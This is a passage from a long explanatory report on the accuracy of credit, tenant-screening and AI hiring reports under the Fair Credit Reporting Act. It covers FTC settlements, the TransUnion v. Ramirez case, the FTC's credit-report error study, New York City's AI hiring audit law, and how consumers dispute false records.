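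The most recent case is against RentGrow, another tenant screener that builds its reports from other agencies' data. The FTC announced a proposed $2.25 million settlement on 9 July 2026, according to Orrick's *FTC announces proposed $2.25M settlement with tenant screening company over alleged FCRA* (2026). The settlement needed a court's approval. GRC Report's *RentGrow to Pay $2.25 Million to Resolve Tenant Screening Allegations* reports that a court had already entered the order, but the FTC's case page, *United States of America v. RentGrow, Inc*, listed the case as pending.

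| Company | Sum | Main changes in the order |
|---|---|---|
| HireRight (2012) | $2.6 million penalty | Reasonable accuracy procedures, timely access to files |
| General Information Services and affiliate (2015) | $10.5 million to consumers, $2.5 million penalty | Matching by middle name, better handling of common names and nicknames, regular audits, an outside consultant |
| RealPage (2018) | $3 million penalty | Reasonable accuracy procedures, compliance reports |
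| AppFolio (2020) | $4.25 million penalty | Reasonable accuracy procedures, no evictions or non-conviction records over seven years old |
| TransUnion and its rental unit (2023) | $11 million to consumers, $4 million penalty | Specific steps to make tenant-screening reports accurate |
| RentGrow (2026, proposed) | $2.25 million penalty | Procedures to prevent duplicate records, no false claims that landlords have received corrected reports |

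Most of these orders largely repeat the statute. The one against General Information Services is much more useful, because it required the companies to change how they matched names and to use disputes to trace the causes of their errors. The six settlements total about $40 million, roughly what a single class action against TransUnion was once worth.

### Sergio Ramirez and the terrorist list

On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a car with his wife. The dealer ordered his credit report from TransUnion, and the report came with an alert that his name matched one in a government database. A salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife had to buy it in her own name.

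The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, with whom it is generally illegal to do business. From 2002, TransUnion sold lenders an extra service that checked applicants against the list. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the software compared only first and last names. It did not use dates of birth, which a bureau's files normally contain. Thousands of law-abiding people shared a name with someone on the list.

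Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file the next day. The company sent him a copy without the alert, then a separate letter telling him he was a potential match. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico. In February 2012 he sued on behalf of himself and everyone else to whom TransUnion had sent a similar letter between January and July 2011, 8,185 people in all. He claimed that TransUnion lacked reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and that its two mailings broke the rules on how to show people their files and explain their rights.

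A jury awarded each of the 8,185 people $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit cut the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each, which reduced the total to about $40 million. Both sides had agreed before the trial that TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of these people to potential creditors during the seven months. TransUnion argued that the other 6,332 had no right to sue.

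In June 2021 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which requires a concrete harm. If the harm is neither physical nor financial, the Court asks whether it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the 1,853 people had suffered a harm much like defamation, because TransUnion had told businesses that these people might be terrorists. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was literally true. Kavanaugh replied that being labelled a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being labelled a terrorist.

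The alerts for the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files. Kavanaugh compared this to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. The plaintiffs argued that TransUnion might have sent the alerts at any time. He answered that a woman who gets home safely ahead of a reckless driver cannot claim damages for a crash that didn't happen. He added that there was no evidence that the 6,332 knew about the alerts.

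The plaintiffs had a better argument about timing. Their claim covered 46 months, but the agreed figure of 1,853 covered only seven of them. People often request their file when they are about to borrow, so TransUnion had probably sent out many of the other reports in the remaining months. Kavanaugh called this a serious argument but held that the plaintiffs should have proved it at trial. Some of the 6,332 had very likely been reported to a lender as possible terrorists, but nobody had shown which.

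Only Ramirez had standing on the claims about the mailings, because there was no evidence that anyone else had even opened the letters.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the Court's three liberals. He argued that Congress had given each person a right to careful handling of their own file, and that a person can sue a company for violating that right without proving further harm. The majority thought this would allow Congress to let anyone enforce the law. Congress could, for instance, give every citizen a right to clean air and let them collect $100 from any business that broke any pollution law anywhere. That comparison is not very close, because the false alerts were in the plaintiffs' own files.

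The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower court, which could reconsider whether it should proceed as a class action, SCOTUSblog reported. At the Ninth Circuit's rate of about $4,900 a person, damages for the 1,853 people would come to about $9 million instead of $40 million. A bureau that stores a false match therefore risks little in damages from federal suits until it sells the report, even if the same faulty software has put false matches in thousands of files.

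AI vendors would benefit less from this limit, because they typically produce a score when an employer wants one and pass it on at once. But applicants might struggle to show that a low rating for "fit" closely resembles defamation, which generally requires a statement that someone could prove false. An applicant who could show that she was denied a job because of the rating would have a more ordinary harm. The Constitution's standing rule also does not apply in state courts, where some people without a concrete harm may still be able to sue.

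### Damages and wilfulness

If an agency negligently breaks the duty of accuracy, the person can recover only actual losses and legal costs. These losses are often hard to prove, since a landlord who rejects Ruth may have several reasons. If the violation was wilful, she can claim statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 instead of actual losses, and a jury can add punitive damages. In the *Ramirez* verdict, the punitive damages were more than six times the statutory damages. Lawyers for a large class therefore have a strong interest in proving wilfulness.

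In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the insurance case mentioned earlier, the Supreme Court held that a company breaks the Act wilfully if it does so knowingly or recklessly. A company that misreads the Act is reckless only if its reading was objectively unreasonable and it ran a substantially greater risk of breaking the law than a merely careless reading would carry. Safeco was not reckless, partly because nobody in authority had yet contradicted its reading.

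This gives companies some protection the first time a question comes up, but much less afterwards. In 2005, six years before Ramirez tried to buy his car, TransUnion placed an OFAC alert on Sandra Cortez's report. The person on the list had a slightly different name and was 27 years younger. A jury found that TransUnion had acted wilfully, and an appeals court upheld the finding in *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010). As Thomas pointed out in his *Ramirez* dissent, TransUnion responded by requiring first and last names to match exactly and by calling the results potential matches. It still did not compare birth dates, which made it hard to argue, when Ramirez sued, that it had not been warned.

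Regulators can also issue warnings through guidance. In 2021 the CFPB issued an opinion that matching by name alone is never a reasonable procedure, and noted that it is especially risky for Hispanic, Asian and Black people, whose surnames are less varied. The CFPB later withdrew that opinion along with its hiring circular. Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi (2026), in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update*, note that the CFPB left in place an opinion on facially false data, meaning entries that cannot be true, such as a debt that fell overdue before the account existed.

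The *Cortez* decision still stands, so a company that matches by name alone would take a considerable risk. Rules that combine a name with part of a birth date are less clearly unlawful. A company that used one could argue under *Safeco* that its reading of "reasonable" was defensible, though a jury might still find it negligent. A screening vendor that uses AI is in a stronger legal position still, because no appeals court has yet decided what the duty of accuracy requires of a model.

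### Why private suits rarely change the software

Someone in Ruth's position may care less about $1,000 than about stopping the company from confusing her with a thief again. She would need an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The Act expressly lets the FTC ask for injunctions but does not mention them in its provisions for private suits. In *Washington v. CSC Credit Services* (2000), an appeals court concluded that Congress had meant to leave injunctions to the government. Most courts have agreed, although some trial judges have not.

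Combined with *Ramirez*, this can leave people at risk of harm unable to get either damages or an injunction. Kavanaugh observed that people who face a serious and imminent risk of harm may have standing to seek an injunction, even if they cannot claim damages. But standing is not enough, because the Act must also provide the remedy. It was too early for the 6,332 people whose alerts TransUnion had stored to get damages, and in most courts they could not have got an order to fix the software either.

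Companies sometimes agree to change their procedures when they settle a private suit. Otherwise the suit can only make bad matching expensive, and the company decides whether better matching would cost less. After *Cortez*, TransUnion evidently thought that new wording and a slightly stricter rule would be enough.

### What changed in matching and what did not

The clearest improvement in matching came from a settlement between state attorneys general and the three nationwide credit bureaus. The bureaus agreed not to put a public record in anyone's file unless it included a Social Security number or date of birth to match. When this took effect in 2017, civil judgments disappeared from their credit reports because so few met the standard. In effect, the bureaus adopted the strict rule from the example above and gave up many real records to avoid false ones.

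Landlords could still buy those records elsewhere. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC settles claims alleging tenant background screening company failed to use reasonable* (2020) points out that tenant screeners have no comparable standard for which records to search or how to match them. The article attributes the make-up of the tenant-screening market partly to the limits on the big three and partly to easy online access to court records. So the settlement probably made credit reports more accurate but left some of the risky matching to lesser-known companies.

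The known changes at those companies are piecemeal. AppFolio changed its main supplier of records in about April 2019, more than a year before it settled. RealPage claims that its newest matching technology leads the market in accuracy. TransUnion told Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, that it had changed how it reports eviction records. None of the companies seems to have published error rates from before and after these changes, so we can't tell how many false matches they prevented.

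Regulators have repeatedly objected to background reports that list one case several times. In 2012 the FTC accused HireRight of doing this with criminal offences, and in 2020 it accused AppFolio of doing it with criminal and eviction cases. In 2023 the agencies wanted TransUnion to stop reporting several filings for one eviction, according to the National Consumer Law Center's statement *CFPB Also Fines TransUnion $8M for Deception About Delays in Security Freezes*. The proposed RentGrow order of 2026 also deals with duplicates, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Seeks $2.25M RentGrow Settlement Over Screening Reports*. Duplicates make someone with one old case look like a habitual offender. They should be much easier to remove than the record of someone else with the same name, since entries for one case usually share a case number. If companies have not learned to do even this from orders against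 their competitors, they probably have not learned to handle common names either.

Lawsuits against screening companies also cannot change what courts publish. Full birth dates in public records would prevent many false matches, but they would expose every defendant to identity theft and make old cases easier to find. In 2021 a California appeals court ruled that a county court could not let the public search its electronic index of criminal cases by date of birth. To tell apart two defendants with the same name in that county, a company may have to send someone to the courthouse to read the file.

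## How often the records are wrong, and how anyone found out

Background-check companies do not seem to publish their error rates, and for a long time nobody had a good figure for credit bureaus either. In a 1992 study commissioned by the bureaus' trade association, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen looked at people who had been refused credit. Only 8% of them asked for their report, and 3% of those who did got the refusal reversed, which implies that about 0.24% of all those refused had been turned down because of errors. In 2004 the campaign group U.S. PIRG had people check their own reports and found mistakes of some kind in 79% of them. The first estimate leaves out anyone who did not request their report, complain and get the decision reversed, while the second treats a misspelt street and a false bankruptcy as equally serious.

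### The study Congress ordered

In the 2003 amendments to the Act, Congress told the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports for eleven years and to report its findings every two years. The agency began with two small pilots, described in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2008). In the first, seven of the 30 participants found errors and said they would dispute them, but only two did. In the second, the researchers wrote the dispute letters and paid the postage, and at least 12 of the 15 people with serious complaints sent them. The pilots also showed that people with good credit were more willing than others to let researchers review their credit reports.

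The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (December 2012) is the main study. The three nationwide bureaus drew a random sample of about 200,000 people from their files, and the FTC had invitations sent to about 28,500 of them. It sent extra letters to people with low scores and offered them $75 to take part, while people with high scores were offered $25. Only 3.9% of those who received a letter joined, but the 1,001 participants had a spread of credit scores similar to the nation's. They were somewhat younger and much better educated than the population, and they may have been more worried about errors than the people who didn't join.

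Each participant went through the same steps:

1. The participant obtained reports from all three bureaus and went through them by telephone with a trained study associate. The associate sometimes cleared up a supposed error, for instance by explaining an unfamiliar company name.
2. If an entry of a kind that affects credit scores still looked wrong, the associate prepared a dispute letter to each bureau concerned. The participant signed and posted it, and the bureau handled it as an ordinary dispute under the Act.
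3. Meanwhile FICO took the original report, which it had kept unchanged, and recalculated the score as if every complaint were right.
4. At least eight weeks later, the associate fetched new reports to see what the bureaus had changed. If they had accepted only some of the complaints, FICO recalculated the original report with just those changes.

Without the unchanged copy, the researchers could not have separated the effect of a correction from the effect of a bill the person had paid in the meantime. The bureaus had also supplied an original sample of tens of thousands of names, so they could not easily pick out the study's disputes for special care.

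### Four error rates from one study

The 1,001 participants reviewed 2,968 reports. The study yields several error rates because a person has three reports, so errors can be counted by person or by report. The rate also depends on which step is counted, since fewer people remain at each step from a complaint to a more expensive loan.

| What happened | People | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| The participant found a potentially material error | 26% | 19% |
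| A bureau changed something after the dispute | 21% | 13% |
| The credit score changed | 13% | 7% |
| The score rose enough to suggest a cheaper car loan | 5% | 2% |

Many corrections had no effect on the score, since one wrong balance among twenty accounts hardly affects it. Of the 211 reports whose score changed, 62 gained more than 25 points and four gained at least 100. The number of points is a poor guide to the harm. The FTC notes that a person can gain 25 points and stay in the same risk category, while a single point can move someone on the border into a better one.

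Error rates are higher by person than by report because a person is counted as having an error if any of their reports has one. If ten people have three reports each, and two of those people each have one report with an error, the error rate is 20% by person but 6.7% by report. Ruth will care about the rate by person, while a regulator comparing bureaus will need the rate by report.

This lets people choose the number that suits them. The FTC's own press release opened with the 5%, then gave the one in five. CDIA, the bureaus' trade association, quotes the press release as finding "just" five percent, which is still ten million of the 200 million people with files. Journalists reported that 42 million credit reports had errors. That is about a fifth of the 200 million, so the figure apparently counts people, not reports. Most of those 42 million would still have got the same loan on the same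 terms.

These error rates are all based on how the bureaus resolved disputes, which does not always show whether an entry was accurate. A bureau must change or delete an entry if the furnisher does not confirm it in time, so some changes may have removed correct information. Other entries stayed because the furnisher insisted they were correct, and some of those may have been wrong. If every complaint had been justified, scores would have changed on 12% of reports instead of 7%.

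This method missed some kinds of error. Participants rarely disputed mistakes in their favour, and they could not easily tell whether an account was missing through error or because the lender had never reported it. The study was also not designed to detect cases where a bureau sends a lender the wrong person's file. It would probably have missed the terrorist alert on Sergio Ramirez, because TransUnion left the alert out of the copy it sent him. The study covered only credit reports, so it does not show how often criminal or eviction checks are wrong.

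### Why the industry's study found less

The Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC), a private research group, published a similar study a year and a half before the FTC's report, with money from CDIA. Its 2,338 participants reviewed 3,876 reports and believed they saw errors in 19% of them. After disputes, 3.1% of the reports had a higher score, compared with 6.6% in the FTC's study. About 0.5% moved to a better risk category, compared with 2.2% in the FTC's.

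Much of the difference between the PERC and FTC results comes from their methods rather than their funding. PERC recruited people from a market research panel and gave them a guidebook, while the FTC had an expert help its participants by telephone and gave them dispute letters ready to sign. PERC's participants disputed only about two thirds of the reports in which they saw errors, despite reminders and rewards. In the FTC's study, 239 of the 263 people with potentially material errors confirmed that they had posted their letters. The two studies also used different credit scores with different risk categories.

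In *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*, Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013) recalculated PERC's results, assuming that the undisputed errors would have had the same outcomes as the disputed ones. The share of reports with a higher score rose from 3.1% to 6.4%, almost the same as the FTC's. The share that moved to a better category rose only to 1.2%, so part of the gap between the studies remains. Turner and his colleagues work for PERC, so they had a reason to argue that the two studies agree, but by recalculating they also conceded that their original figures were probably too low.

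The paper criticises newspapers and advocacy groups, with some justification, for confusing rates for people with rates for reports. Its own abstract makes the same mistake when it says that 2.2% of the FTC's participants had an error that put them in a worse category. The correct figure for participants was 5.2%.

Two of their observations are useful for any shared evaluator. First, errors add up when a company gathers data from many places. If ten furnishers each have a mistake in 1% of their records, nearly 10% of the combined files will contain one, even if the bureau adds no mistakes. Second, the bureaus often make different errors. In the FTC's study, 4.1% of people had at least one report whose score moved by 30 points or more, but only 1.6% saw an average change that large across all three. A lender that averages the three scores, or looks at another bureau's report, will therefore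 reduce the effect of many mistakes, but an applicant has no such protection when every employer uses the same product to score them.

### The people who still disagreed

For its last report under the mandate, in 2015, the FTC again surveyed participants whose complaints the bureaus had not fully accepted. Of the 121 who answered, 37 now agreed that the disputed entries were correct. The other 84 still thought that at least one was wrong, and half of those planned to give up the dispute. Two people from the original study, about 1% of those whose reports the bureaus had changed, found that negative information a bureau had deleted was back in their file.

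The follow-up could not establish who was right, since a person who has argued with a bank for three years may be stubborn or may have proof. But it suggests that the number of disputes a company receives is a poor measure of its accuracy, because people stop complaining for reasons other than being satisfied.

These figures describe files from more than a decade ago, before the bureaus dropped civil judgments in 2017, so the 5% is too old to quote as today's rate. Turner and colleagues recommended repeating the same measurement every few years, because only a fixed method can show whether accuracy is improving. The FTC's mandate ended with the 2015 report.

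### What an AI score lacks

The FTC's study depended on four things that were in place before the researchers began. People had a legal right to see their files. The bureau and the consumer usually agreed on which fact was in dispute, such as a payment date, and had a procedure for checking it. Congress had ordered the work and kept the order in force through two pilots that produced no usable statistics. Finally, the industry cooperated, with the bureaus voluntarily supplying the sample and FICO recalculating the scores.

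An AI score for a job applicant has hardly any of these. Ruth has a right to see what Eightfold or a similar vendor holds on her only if the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers that vendor, and the courts have not decided whether it does. Cooperation is up to the vendor. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records, but they know of no practical way to get such data from other vendors, and they worry that their findings will discourage companies from sharing any.

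The hardest thing to replace is a fact to check the prediction against. If a model gives Ruth a 20% chance of doing well in a job and the hospital rejects her, nobody can find out how she would have done. Even if the hospital hires her and she does very well, that doesn't clearly show the prediction was wrong, because a 20% chance means that about one in five such people should do well. The closest substitute is to check the facts that went into the score and test predictions on groups, which takes more work than a phone call and a letter.

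### New York's bias audits

The closest thing to a legal mandate is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity.

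*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early effects, calls these "disparate impact" audits because they measure only that kind of bias. They do not check for errors about individuals. Software that ignored every résumé and picked people at random would normally pass with very high scores. So would a tool that often confused applicants with other people of the same name, as long as it did so equally often in every group. Even bias can disappear from the figures when an auditor merges many employers' data, as the pymetrics records showed.

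The law also lets employers decide whether it applies to them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that, under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. A hospital that says its recruiters give equal weight to the score and the cover letter therefore needs no audit. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every published audit up to early November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Outsiders cannot tell which of the other companies are breaking the law and which ones it does not cover.

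In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the law's first two years. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

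Waiting for complaints was a bad plan anyway. In the FTC's first pilot, most people who knew of an error did not follow through, and an applicant who has never seen her score has much less basis for a complaint. The Comptroller's comparison shows that a second reviewer with the same documents can measure how well a regulator works, but it checked only whether companies had published proper audits, not whether their tools judged anyone correctly.

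The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including those to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement by the department, though it is unclear how much of this will concern hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. This resembles what Congress asked of the FTC in 2003, but a study of employees may leave out applicants whom the tools screened out.

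### What an error study of an AI evaluator could measure

An equivalent of the FTC's study would need several measurements, since no single error rate covers both a false fact and a bad prediction.

The easiest is repeatability, meaning whether the evaluator gives the same person the same result twice. Researchers would submit each application many times, with changes that should not matter, such as a different font or place in the queue. Suppose Ruth has a probability p of making the shortlist each time. Two runs give her different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 2% if p is 0.99 and 50% if p is 0.5. A study should therefore report how many applicants could be either shortlisted or rejected, as well as the average change in score. The FTC counted changes of risk category as well as points for the same reason. A good result would prove little by itself, because a pymetrics model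 produces the same output from the same game results, whether or not that output is useful.

The FTC's method carries over best to the next kind of error, false factual premises. Ruth and a study associate would review whatever the vendor had collected or inferred about her, along with any reasons the model gave. If the software had missed her four years in intensive care, she could prove it with a letter from her old hospital. The vendor would then correct the fact and rerun the same model with everything else unchanged. Because a language model's answers can vary, the vendor would have to run it many times both before and after the correction. As in the credit study, the results would run from alleged errors to confirmed errors, changed scores and changed decisions.

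This second run matters because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determined its score. It also requires the vendor to keep the exact version of the model, the instructions and the data it used on Ruth, much as FICO kept the original reports. If the foundation model provider withdraws that version before the checks are finished, nobody can repeat the evaluation. To find out how many errors people overlook, researchers could plant some false entries and see who notices, as Turner and colleagues suggested for credit reports.

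The FTC's study checked whether the entries behind credit scores were right, but it did not test the scores' validity, meaning whether they predicted default. To test validity in hiring, researchers would compare scores with what happened later, such as whether people stayed in the job and how supervisors who had not seen the scores rated them. But employers learn how someone performs only if they hire them. To learn about applicants the software ranks low, some employers would have to ignore the ranking for a random few of them and give them the same chance as those it ranks high. This would cost money, but without it a vendor can never find out that its model rejects good people.

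Even if a model passed this test perfectly, organisations using it would turn away people who could do the work. If it gives each of 100 applicants a 20% chance of success and is exactly right about the group, rejecting them all excludes 20 people who would have done well, none of whom has an error to dispute. A study can count these people, which no one can do now, but it can't identify them.

The last measurement is systemic rejection, which requires following the same people across employers. The right unit is the person, as in the left-hand column of the FTC's results, because a rate per application doesn't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Researchers would also want to know how many of the people rejected everywhere could have done one of the jobs, which the pymetrics records could not show.

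Such people are rare, so it is hard to sample enough of them. At the rate in the pymetrics data, 1,000 people who had each applied for ten positions would include about 40 whom the software never recommended. If independent assessors judged half of those 40 to be capable, the true share could still be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. A study would have to seek out more of them, as the FTC did when it sent extra invitations to people with low credit scores.

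No vendor or employer can do this alone, since each sees only its own applicants. The yearly workforce figures that large American employers send to the government don't help, because they are anonymous totals that nobody can link across employers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get vendors' records, and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. Their model is the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which imposes such a duty on online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

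Vendors could fairly object that this would expose applicants' private information. The FTC faced the same problem and handled it by separating names from credit data. The bureaus gave each person in the sample a number. The company that posted the invitations had the names but no credit data, and the FTC had the scores but never learned whose they were. Only the researchers who spoke to participants saw both, after each participant had agreed. Hiring vendors could do the same, as long as they all gave Ruth the same number.

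## How a person finds out and gets a record corrected

In the FTC's study, a trained associate went through participants' credit reports with them and wrote their dispute letters. Someone who has just lost a job has to do this alone, and may not know that a report played a part. The FCRA requires several notices so that people find out about a report and can dispute it.

### How Ruth hears about the report

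Suppose a hospital offers Ruth Johnson a job with access to controlled drugs, on condition that it finds nothing worrying in her credit report. Her file at one of the nationwide bureaus contains a $9,000 debt that has gone to a collector, but the debt belongs to another woman with the same name.

Before the hospital orders a report on Ruth, it must tell her in writing that it may order one and get her written permission. The notice must be a separate document, so an employer can't hide it in the small print of an application form. Asking permission gives Ruth little control, since the hospital can reject her if she refuses, but she at least learns that there will be a report. The applicants in the Eightfold lawsuit complain that nobody told them there would be one.

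If the hospital then wants to withdraw the offer because of the debt, it must first send Ruth a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. This notice is the most valuable one, because she sees the false debt while the job is still open. But the Act does not specify how long the hospital must wait before withdrawing the offer. Employers commonly wait about five business days, while a bureau has 30 days to deal with a dispute. Ruth's best hope is to persuade the recruiter directly, though the hospital has no duty to believe her or hold the job for her.

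After the hospital rejects Ruth, it must send her an adverse action notice with the bureau's name, address and telephone number, and a statement that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. She then has 60 days to ask for a free copy of her file. A lender or landlord has to send her only this later notice, so if a lender refuses her a car loan because of the same debt, she finds out after the refusal. If both notices name the same bureau, she can guess that the two refusals have the same cause. Someone rejected by ten employers through the same AI vendor has no such clue unless the employers have to name the vendor.

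### What Ruth can see of a score

Once Ruth knows which bureau to ask, she can see nearly everything in her file. The main exception is credit scores and other "risk scores or predictors", which the Act does not require agencies to include when they show people their files. Under separate rules, a lender that refuses Ruth because of a credit score must tell her the score, the range of possible scores, and the key factors that lowered it. It must normally list up to four factors, plus a fifth if recent applications for credit counted heavily against her.

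A key factor is a short phrase, such as "account in collection" or "balances too high compared with credit limits". The first would help Ruth find the false debt, but she would not learn how many points the debt had taken off her score, or whether the lender would have accepted her without it. Key factors are also little help to someone whose file is accurate but who thinks the formula gives her the wrong score, because the Act gives her no way to dispute the formula.

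These rules cover scores that predict how people will handle credit, so they would not apply to a rating for a nursing job. Even if a court decides that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, the company might be able to leave the Match Score out when an applicant asks for her file. She would probably still see the score if the employer followed the Act, because the employer must give her a copy of the report, which includes the score, before rejecting her. But nobody would have to tell her which factors had lowered it.

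### The thirty days

Ruth now writes to the bureau to dispute the debt. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out what the bureau must do, and another section of the Act covers the collector. The main steps are these:

1. Within five business days, the bureau must notify the collector and pass on "all relevant information" that Ruth has sent.
2. The collector must investigate, taking account of that information, and report the result to the bureau.
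3. Within 30 days of receiving the dispute, the bureau must finish its own reinvestigation. It must correct or delete the entry if it is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify. If Ruth sends more relevant information during the 30 days, the bureau can take up to 15 days longer, unless it has already found a problem with the entry.
4. Within five business days of finishing, the bureau must send Ruth the result in writing and a copy of her revised report.

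The whole process can therefore take more than five weeks, or more than seven with the extension, and by then the hospital has probably hired someone else. A bureau can avoid most of the paperwork by deleting the entry within three business days. It can also stop early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous or that Ruth has not sent enough information to investigate. It then has five business days to tell her why it stopped and what information is missing.

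The rule on unverifiable entries helps Ruth most. She would find it hard to prove that she never borrowed $9,000, but she does not have to. If the collector has lost its records or does not reply, the bureau must remove the debt. However, the rule also gives people a reason to dispute debts they do owe, hoping that nobody will confirm them in time. Credit repair companies charge customers for sending such disputes in bulk. These disputes are a real problem for the bureaus and make them more suspicious of honest letters like Ruth's.

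If the bureau decides to keep the debt on her file, Ruth can ask how it decided, and it must describe the procedure within 15 days. She can also add a statement to her file. The bureau can limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it. Later reports must mention the dispute and include her statement or a summary of it. A lender's employee might read the statement, but credit scoring formulas don't use it.

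Ruth could also dispute the debt with the collector directly. But she can sue the collector for a poor investigation only if she has disputed it through a bureau, so her letter to the bureau matters even if she expects the collector to be more helpful.

### How a letter becomes a code

The weakest point in this process is the message from the bureau to the furnisher. The nationwide bureaus and their furnishers exchange disputes through a shared system called e-OSCAR. A bureau employee or the bureau's software reduces Ruth's complaint to one or two codes from a fixed list, such as the code meaning that the account is not hers. The message can also include a short line of text and, since a 2013 upgrade, copies of her documents.

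Suppose Ruth explains in her letter that the other Ruth Johnson has a different middle name and has always lived in Ohio, and encloses a copy of her own driving licence. If the bureau sends only the code, the collector learns only that someone denies owing the money, which debt collectors hear all the time. The bureau could use the same code for a woman whose former husband took out the loan, or a man whose identity was stolen. An investigator would need to check different things in each case, but couldn't tell from the code which case this was.

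In Ruth's case, the collector is also the wrong company to ask. It checks its records, finds that a Ruth Johnson owes $9,000, and confirms the debt. That answer is true, but the bureau put the debt in the wrong woman's file, and only the bureau can work out why its matching software did that. If the bureau reinvestigates only by asking the furnisher and accepting the reply, it will tend to miss its own errors.

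Bureaus have a strong financial reason to work this way. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to respond to disputes covering 38 million entries, according to Jacobs (2026), a reporter for the non-profit news organisation ProPublica. That is about 222,000 entries per worker, or about 32 seconds per entry for someone working eight hours a day for 250 days. One letter can dispute many entries, and software handles part of the work, so this figure is not the length of a real investigation. Even so, the workers had time to read documents in only a small fraction of cases. TransUnion told ProPublica that it has since hired more people but did not say how many.

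Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had better evidence than most people could find. All three bureaus listed her former husband's $240,000 student loan as hers, which lowered her credit score by about 85 points. She disputed the loan with them twice, then complained through the CFPB in June 2025. All three replied that they had verified the debt. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for it. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it did not believe the dispute had come from her. In January 2026 she sued all three.

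The bureaus have not given their side of Sheppard's case, though TransUnion told ProPublica that it cannot change what a furnisher has reported without sufficient documents and clear instructions. The Act requires a bureau to "review and consider" what a person sends, but generally lets the bureau decide how much weight to give it. Congress has made an exception for veterans. If a veteran sends proof that the Department of Veterans Affairs is liable for a medical debt, the bureau must delete the debt, even if the furnisher disagrees. A similar rule for other official documents would have helped Sheppard, although bureaus would need a way to detect forgeries.

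### How far one correction reaches

If the bureau deletes the false debt, all its later reports on Ruth should be right. She does not need to know who will buy them or convince any buyer that the debt is false, which is the great advantage of a shared file.

The bureau does not automatically tell those who have already bought the report about the correction. Ruth can ask it to notify any she names who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if it was for employment. The hospital that rejected her would then learn of the mistake, but it has no duty to reconsider.

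Ruth may also need more than one correction, because each of the three bureaus has a file on her. Congress made the bureaus set up an automated system through which a furnisher such as the collector can report an error to all of them. The system helps if the collector's own record was wrong, but not if a bureau matched a correct record to the wrong person, because the collector then has nothing to correct. It also covers only the nationwide bureaus, so Ruth may have to start again with a background-check company that made a similar mistake.

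The Act has a special rule for resellers, which assemble reports from other agencies' data without keeping files of their own. If Ruth disputes something with a reseller, the reseller has five business days to decide whether it caused the error. If it did, it must fix the report within 20 days of receiving her dispute. Otherwise it must pass the dispute to the agency that supplied the data, which investigates and sends the result back through the reseller. The rule lets Ruth complain to the only company she knows about, without being sent from one company to the next, and requires the company that holds the data to correct it.

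### When a deleted debt comes back

A deleted debt could easily reappear with the furnisher's next monthly update. Under the Act, a bureau may put it back only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. The bureau must then tell Ruth in writing within five business days and give her the furnisher's name and address. It must also have reasonable procedures to prevent deleted entries from reappearing by accident. The FTC's follow-up study found few cases of deleted entries reappearing.

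However, if the collector sells the $9,000 debt to another company, the buyer may report it under its own name and a new account number. A bureau that looks only for the old furnisher's entry will treat the debt as new, so it will not ask for a certificate or warn Ruth, who may not find out until another employer rejects her. To prevent this, the bureau would have to compare new entries with its records of deleted ones, using details such as the amount and the original lender.

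### The cases against Experian and Equifax

In a lawsuit filed on 7 January 2025, the CFPB (2025) accused Experian of failing at almost every step of this process. It alleges that Experian did not pass on all the relevant information about disputes, including people's documents, and that Experian accepted furnishers' answers even when they were improbable or illogical, or when it had evidence that the furnisher was unreliable. The CFPB also alleges that Experian sent people confusing or contradictory results and lacked basic matching tools to stop deleted debts from coming back under a new furnisher's name.

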